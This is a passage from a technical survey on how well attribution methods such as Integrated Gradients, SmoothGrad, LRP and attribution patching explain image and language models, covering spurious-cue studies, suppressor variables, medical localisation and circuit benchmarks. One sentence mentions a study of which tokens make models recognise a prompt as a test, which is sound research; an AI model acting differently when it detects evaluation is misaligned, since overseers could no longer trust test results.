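Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on photographs in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal. They compared maps from 15 methods with a mask that gave all the importance to the background, and IG had the highest structural similarity (SSIM), at 0.70. The lowest scores were 0.063 for squared SmoothGrad and 0.075 for VarGrad. With a second mask, based on each method's own map of the background alone, VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98.

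Zhou and colleagues dispute this ground truth too. They found that a network trained on the same data could also do well using the animals alone. The 97% shows that the original network could use the background, but not that it ignored the animals.

The maps were less helpful for other faults. In one test, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the mislabelled images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps were of little use for finding the wrong labels. In another test, they computed IG maps of clothing pictures using two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had an SSIM of 0.69 but a rank correlation of about zero, so they looked alike but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

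The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

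Testers shown IG maps gave the same median rating to the normal model and the one that relied on the background. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without any map. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

### Cues the user doesn't suspect

In those experiments, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who is given a network for reading knee X-rays and doesn't know it relies on a hospital tag in the corner. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other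 classes switched the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then gave both kinds of network images with the tag and measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Hands, uses tag | Hands, ignores tag | Knees, uses tag | Knees, ignores tag | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
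|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, IG highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the network that did not use it as for the one that did. The gradient highlighted it more strongly for the network that did not use it. A bright tag on a map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

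The engineer may also have only images without the tag. The paper reports that the maps give no warning on such images, but its numbers support this less clearly. The two networks' IG maps of hands had a similarity of 0.35, which the researchers class as weak, so the maps did differ. The stronger reason to doubt that the maps would warn the engineer is that the engineer has only one network and can't compare its maps with those of a normal one.

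In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5, and only some of them were told which cues to look for. Among those who weren't told, the median rating for models that relied on a cue was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was also 3 among those who were told. The only group to reject these models, with a median of 2, was told about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines.

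Maps may contain more information than people can see in them. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human with a classifier trained to tell whether a map came from a network that relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 90% of the time even when the stripe was missing from a picture of the class it had been planted in.

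However, this classifier needs many example maps from networks known to rely on that cue, which the engineer doesn't have. The same paper reports a more serious problem with the similarity scores. In a simulated example, completely random heatmaps scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while a perfect method scores 1. Small differences between scores, like those in the table above, may therefore mean little.

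### Gradients that highlight the wrong half

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* combines planted cues with retraining. Its test, DiffROAR, trains one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the result should be positive. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten groups of ImageNet classes, it was negative when the test kept less than about 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification. For adversarially trained networks, it was positive.

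To find out why, the researchers built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 with a square pattern that is the same for both classes, and the digit is randomly at the top or the bottom. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the pattern no longer stood out.

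The paper calls this feature leakage, because the gradient highlights places where useful features appear in other images. It proves the effect for a very wide network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data. In the smallest case, an input has ten numbers, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 and determines the class. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every input correctly, and its slope is 1 for all five features, including the four that are zero.

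These slopes are accurate, since raising any of the five features would raise the output, but they don't show which feature decided this case. IG with a baseline of zero would give the whole score to the one feature that isn't zero. IG loses this advantage when the uninformative part of the input differs from the baseline, as the square pattern in BlockMNIST differs from a black baseline.

### Noise that a good model needs

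So far, a map has counted as correct if it highlights what the network uses. Some researchers also want the highlighted features to be informative about the target, and the two requirements can conflict.

Suppose the target is a signal that is either 1 or −1. One sensor records x₁, the signal plus noise, and another records x₂, the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ removes the noise and is always right. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the target, but the model can't remove the noise without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

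If the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5), and IG with a baseline of zero gives (1.5, −0.5). If the noise is −2, the input is (−1, −2) and IG gives (−1, 2). In the second case, the sensor that recorded the signal appears to count against the correct answer and the pure noise for it.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, regard this as a failure. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Using a similar two-feature problem, they show that the gradient, IG, SHAP and LIME all give the suppressor a non-zero score. (Their IG formula contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model, but the corrected formula leads to the same conclusion.) Testing importance by removing a feature also gives the suppressor a non-zero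 score, so deletion scores can't reveal the problem.

The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero also use the training data. One of them, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the sensor example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the noise, so the scores are (1, 0).

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP, LRP, LIME and several other methods couldn't rule out suppressors. It also cautions that it's hard to estimate how large the problem is in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a person who follows an explanation and changes a suppressor could change the model's prediction without affecting the real outcome.

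The other reading is that the IG map is right, because the model does use x₂. Suppose the second sensor breaks and reports 0 when the noise is −2. The model's output changes from 1 to −1, which is wrong. An engineer whose map gave x₂ a score of zero would have no reason to expect this.

Judging features one at a time can also miss important ones. If the target is whether two coin flips differ, neither flip alone is associated with it, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) accepts that explanations shouldn't credit irrelevant features, but argues that measuring each feature separately isn't enough and that we also need to know how the features cause one another.

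The second reading seems right for questions about the model, and IG's score for x₂ is not evidence that IG is unfaithful. The first group's warning still holds for questions about the world, such as which measurements are signs of a disease. A researcher who took x₂ for a sign of the disease would be wrong even though the map was faithful.

### The same watermark in three roles

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps distinguish a useful watermark from a useless one. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it was at most a suppressor. In the third, no photograph had it.

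The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was no longer informative. But in all three groups and with all five methods tested, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present.

For IG, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image.

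The baseline probably explains part of IG's result. The researchers used default settings, which for IG usually means a baseline of zero. Zero originally meant black, and a black baseline favours the pixels that the watermark brightened. When they reversed the encoding so that zero meant white, IG gave the watermarked area less importance in the first two groups, although the pictures were the same.

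The study also took absolute values of the scores before averaging them. If a network cancels out a watermark by adding some of its pixels and subtracting others, the signed scores can sum to zero while their absolute values are large. So the result is strong evidence against using the usual unsigned heatmap to detect shortcuts, but weaker evidence against the underlying IG scores.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

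Medical images seem to offer a simpler test, because a radiologist can outline the disease. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested how well eight methods, including IG, located pneumonia or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It also checked whether the maps depended on the network's weights and whether they stayed similar for retrained networks and other architectures. Every method failed at least one of the tests, and none located the disease as well as a network trained to locate it.

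*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best of the seven, but all of them did worse than the human benchmark. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complex shapes.

Better networks might be expected to produce better maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested this with 11 networks, five methods and three datasets. If an expert's outline contains K pixels, their main measure takes the K highest-scoring pixels of the map and counts what share lie inside the outline. A random map scores, on average, the share of the image that the outline covers. These are the results for IG with the smallest ResNet and the largest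 network:

| Images | Random map | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | ViT-L/16, 303 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.228 | 0.214 |
| X-rays of collapsed lungs | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.347 | 0.328 |

The larger network did slightly worse on all three. Across all the networks and methods, most statistical comparisons showed no improvement with depth or size. Pretraining usually made the predictions more accurate but didn't consistently improve the maps. Both networks in the table classified the COVID-19 images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but their IG maps were only a little better than random at finding the infection.

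A second measure was how well positive scores fell inside the outline and negative scores outside it. IG got about 0.5 everywhere, the same as random scores would. The outlines of collapsed lungs cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a map can miss them by a small distance and score close to zero. Small outlines are a less convincing explanation for the COVID-19 results, because those outlines cover 18% of the image.

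Low localisation doesn't show that a map is unfaithful, because the outline marks the disease and the network may have used something else. Clark and colleagues mention that networks can learn cues such as chest tubes, or the markers that technicians place on portable X-rays, instead of the disease. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube used to treat it, a faithful map highlights the tube and may score close to zero for localisation. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that their networks may rely on cues outside the outlines.

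High localisation doesn't show that a map is faithful either. A method that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray without using the network would score higher than a random map on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues write that agreement with human judgment supports only plausibility. To tell a bad map from a bad network, a researcher has to change the image, for example by covering the tube, and run the network again.

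### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement. They turned the answers into measures, such as whether two methods pick the same top features, rank them in the same order and give them the same signs.

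These measures can conflict. On the linear model 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 3), for example, the gradient and IG agree on the top two features and their signs but rank the features in opposite order.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. When shown conflicting explanations, many data scientists chose between them with improvised rules, such as preferring the method with the better-known theory or the explanation that matched their intuition.

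Judging saliency maps by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults in the network. A doctor will probably find a map that highlights the bone more convincing than one that highlights a hospital tag. If the network relies on the tag, a doctor who goes by intuition will discard the map that could have revealed the fault.

Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they are right, since all five methods in the watermark study highlighted the watermark whether or not it was informative. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before examining the real model, developers train other models that are certain to use a known cue and check which methods find it. The results of Adebayo and colleagues in 2022 suggest also testing the methods on models that ignore the cue. If a method highlights the cue in both sets of models, developers can't use it to tell which kind of model they have.

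## Attribution in language models

A language model represents each token in a text, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. A token's saliency score is usually the sum of the scores for these numbers. Saliency methods can also score a model's internal components. Researchers can check those scores by replacing a component's output, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring the effect, which provides a reference answer that saliency maps for images lack.

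### Between zero and a word

For text, the baseline is often an embedding of all zeros or that of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length. Unlike a black image, which is at least a possible picture, these baselines don't represent ordinary text. The points between such a baseline and a real word are even less like normal input. Halfway from zero to "good", every number in the embedding is half its usual size, and the vocabulary normally contains no word with that embedding. The model never trained on such inputs, so its slopes there may have little to do with how it processes real words.

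Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, make the path pass closer to real words. Their method starts at the word's embedding and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours. It keeps each value in the anchor's embedding that lies between the corresponding values for the word and the baseline, and moves the others into that range. Suppose the word is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (3, 5). The 3 stays because it is between 4 and 0. The 5 is outside the range from 2 to 0, so with ten steps the method replaces it with 1.8, a tenth of the way from 2 to 0. The next point on the path is (3, 1.8), and the method searches for the next anchor from the original anchor, (3, 5).

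The adjusted points usually aren't words either, but they are closer to words than IG's points are. For the language model RoBERTa on short film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.669 with IG to 0.439 with the better of two versions of discretized IG. Discretized IG beat IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Integrated gradients changes all the words in a sentence at once, so they might not make sense together even if every point on the path were a real word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) therefore changes one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The baseline for that word is the mask token, which models like BERT are trained to fill in.

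The scores for one word now add up to the model's output for the sentence minus its output with that word masked, but the scores for the whole sentence no longer add up to the total change. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, each feature gets 1, so the scores sum to 2 although the output changes by 1. Because only one word moves at a time, its total is the effect of masking it. Running the model once more with that word masked measures this effect without gradients and gives the same ranking of words with much less computation.

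Sequential IG beat IG in 23 of 27 comparisons. The tests masked the highest- or lowest-scoring words, which probably favours Sequential IG because its scores measure the effect of masking. Enguehard's more informative result is that plain IG, with the mask token as the baseline, beat Discretized IG in 26 of the 27 comparisons. This suggests that the choice of baseline matters more than keeping the path close to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) nevertheless returned to curved paths near real words and reported better results than existing methods on almost all its measures.

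People still use the zero baseline on newer models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies IG to Microsoft's Phi-3 models to find which tokens make them classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It multiplies the average gradient by the embedding itself, which amounts to a baseline of zeros. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns against this. In its example, IG gave most of the influence to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The paper attributes this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they are, and concludes that IG performs poorly on large language models.

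*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of hate speech, IG concentrated on a few explicitly toxic words and missed words that matter in context. But masking IG's top words sharply lowered the model's accuracy, so the model may really have relied on those few words.

### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one token indicated the label "positive" and another "negative". In the second, these tokens counted only if a third was present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label. Models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with these shortcuts, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance on the same texts.

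The researchers then checked what share of the planted tokens came at the top of each ranking. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. These are averages over the three shortcuts and three datasets:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of each token's gradient vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
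| IG, baseline of mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) tokens | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine cases, so integrating did not improve precision. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 hardly helped.

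Averaging the components of a token's gradient, instead of taking the vector's length, cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative components cancelled. The test doesn't include models that ignore the planted tokens, so a method that always highlights unusual tokens would also score well.

Deletion tests for text have their own problems. In one version, a token's score sets the probability of keeping it, so a method with higher average scores leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

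### Replacing an activation

Most current language models are transformers. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter for a task. For example, they might start with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", and write an altered version in which the second "John" is another name. They then run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one it had on the altered prompt. The change in the output is that component's effect.

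This takes one run per component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion components in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the estimate is

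(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. This is gradient × input with a′ as the baseline, up to the sign, and it has the same weakness as the gradient in the first counterexample to Sensitivity.

Suppose a component's score z passes through a sigmoid gate, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and that z is 10 on the original prompt and −10 on the altered one. Replacing z lowers the gate's output from about 1 to about 0. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at z = 10, which is only 0.000045, by the change of −20. The resulting estimate is −0.0009, which misses more than 99.9% of the effect. Attention works this way because, when only one token's key changes, the share of attention that token receives is a sigmoid of its score.

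### Two repairs and how they were checked

Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention exactly after replacing a query or key, the vectors whose match determines how much attention a token gets. They use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For the gate, their method multiplies the actual change in the gate's output, −0.9999, by the slope of whatever comes next. If that slope is 1, the estimate is exact.

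AtP* also reduces errors that arise when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, it gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so an accidental cancellation is less likely to hide a component.

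To check the estimates, the researchers patched components one by one in the order each method ranked them, and counted the runs needed to find those with the largest true effects. A component ranked too high wastes one run, but an important one ranked near the bottom may never be found. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, and AtP* improved on it further. They also patched random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

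Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used IG's solution instead. They score edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, and average the gradient over five points between the two prompts' embeddings. They call this edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. If we interpolate the gate's score in the same way, the slopes at −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10 average 0.043, and the estimate is −0.86, which is still 14% too small but no longer close to zero.

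The points on this path have the same defect as before, since a blend of "John" and "Sally" is not a word. But both ends are real prompts, so the researchers could compare the scores with the effects of actual replacement, which they did for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on six tasks. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, and the correlation was always lower for the version without IG. But EAP-IG's errors weren't consistently smaller, and it matched the true ranking better only among about the top 50 edges.

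They also tested circuits, small sets of edges that should be enough for the model to do the task. To do this, they replaced the activations of all edges outside the circuit with those from the altered prompt. On subject–verb agreement, circuits found without IG failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, but those found with EAP-IG did not. On the task with Mary and John, circuits based on exact patching quickly recovered over 80% of the model's performance, but those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%.

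### Where the error comes from

In an early comparison on edges, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. Researchers suspected that the errors came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations throughout the network. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small hardly improved attribution patching's accuracy.

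Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the component. They add the next term of the Taylor series to the estimate:

∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's curvature alone gave errors of over 750%, worse than no correction. This is compatible with the results of Kramár and colleagues, whose exact recomputation of attention mainly improves the estimates for queries and keys.

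A large ratio of the second term to the first, in absolute value, indicates that the estimate is unreliable. For the gate, the ratio is 10, which correctly flags the problem. But adding the second term only changes the estimate from −0.0009 to −0.010, because the curvature at z = 10 is also tiny. Splitting the change into five steps gives −0.86, about the same as IG. In tests on real models, the multi-step version matched or beat IG with less computation. It cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, where IG would have needed about 25 GPU-days per task.

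Large errors in attribution patching may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. Patching a few well-chosen components exactly could therefore remove most of the error.

The estimates fail more broadly in some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of 0.089 between their results, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the true effect was negative.

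### Benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by the circuits they find. It tests circuits of many sizes in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A circuit's faithfulness is 0 if it performs no better than the model with every component replaced, and 1 if it matches the full model. The benchmark's two scores are CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (higher is better), and CMD, the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1 (lower is better).

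EAP-IG had the best average on both scores in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published updated results after an open competition. These are from the task with Mary and John:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
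| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods, two using IG | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The advantage of IG depends on the score. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than the version without IG in all 11 combinations of model and task, but on CMD it was better in four, worse in three and equal in four.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it is slow, but they also point to a more basic limitation, which is that its reference scores are exact only for replacing one component at a time, while a circuit requires replacing thousands at once. For example, if the output is max(a, b) and both components go from 1 to 0 on the altered prompt, replacing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, even though replacing both lowers the output to 0.

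Methods that learn which components to keep can account for such combinations. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains one score per component so that the model still does the task when only the k highest-scoring components stay intact, with a new random k at every step. After one training step, the scores are expected to equal a version of IG, so further training can be seen as improving on it. The method ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

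*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of Matryoshka's lead in CPR came from overshooting, where a circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues themselves note that this can push faithfulness far above 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 at every size has a CPR of 2, while a perfect copy of the model's behaviour has a CPR of only 1. *Slaying the Hydra* also reports an average CMD, over 12 combinations of model and task, of about 0.92 for Matryoshka and 0.24 for its own method. CMD deserves more weight when the goal is to explain what the model does.

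### LRP for transformers

LRP needs new rules for attention and normalisation layers. Early versions for transformers applied such rules in the attention blocks but not to the activation functions in the MLP layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP, a later version, can be computed as gradient × input with altered backward rules (*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, 2026). It needs only one backward pass.

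RelP, a related method for patching, multiplies the change in activation by an LRP signal instead of the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it alongside EAP-IG, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it in place of IG in the benchmark's two best attribution methods. Zhang and Wang say RelP produces more faithful circuits.

LRP usually passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, which amounts to using the output divided by the input in place of the slope. For the gate, that ratio is 1/10, so multiplying by −20 gives an estimate of −2. This estimate doesn't vanish as the gradient's does, but it is twice the true change. On the benchmark, Matryoshka beat both AttnLRP and IG in CPR by a statistically significant margin, though the same caveat about overshooting applies.

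### The altered prompt is a baseline

The effect of replacing an activation also depends on what replaces it. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the altered prompt changes "John" to a random name, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, which isn't the same as naming the right person. A component that recognises that the sentence needs a name will be equally active on both prompts, so it will get a score of zero, like the black feathers on a black baseline.

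In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid using altered prompts. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions the gradients share, assuming that these reflect the task rather than the wording. On GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, their rankings did about as well as edge attribution patching and its variants, or better. However, they still tested the rankings by replacing components' activations with those from altered prompts, so the results depend on the choice of altered prompts.
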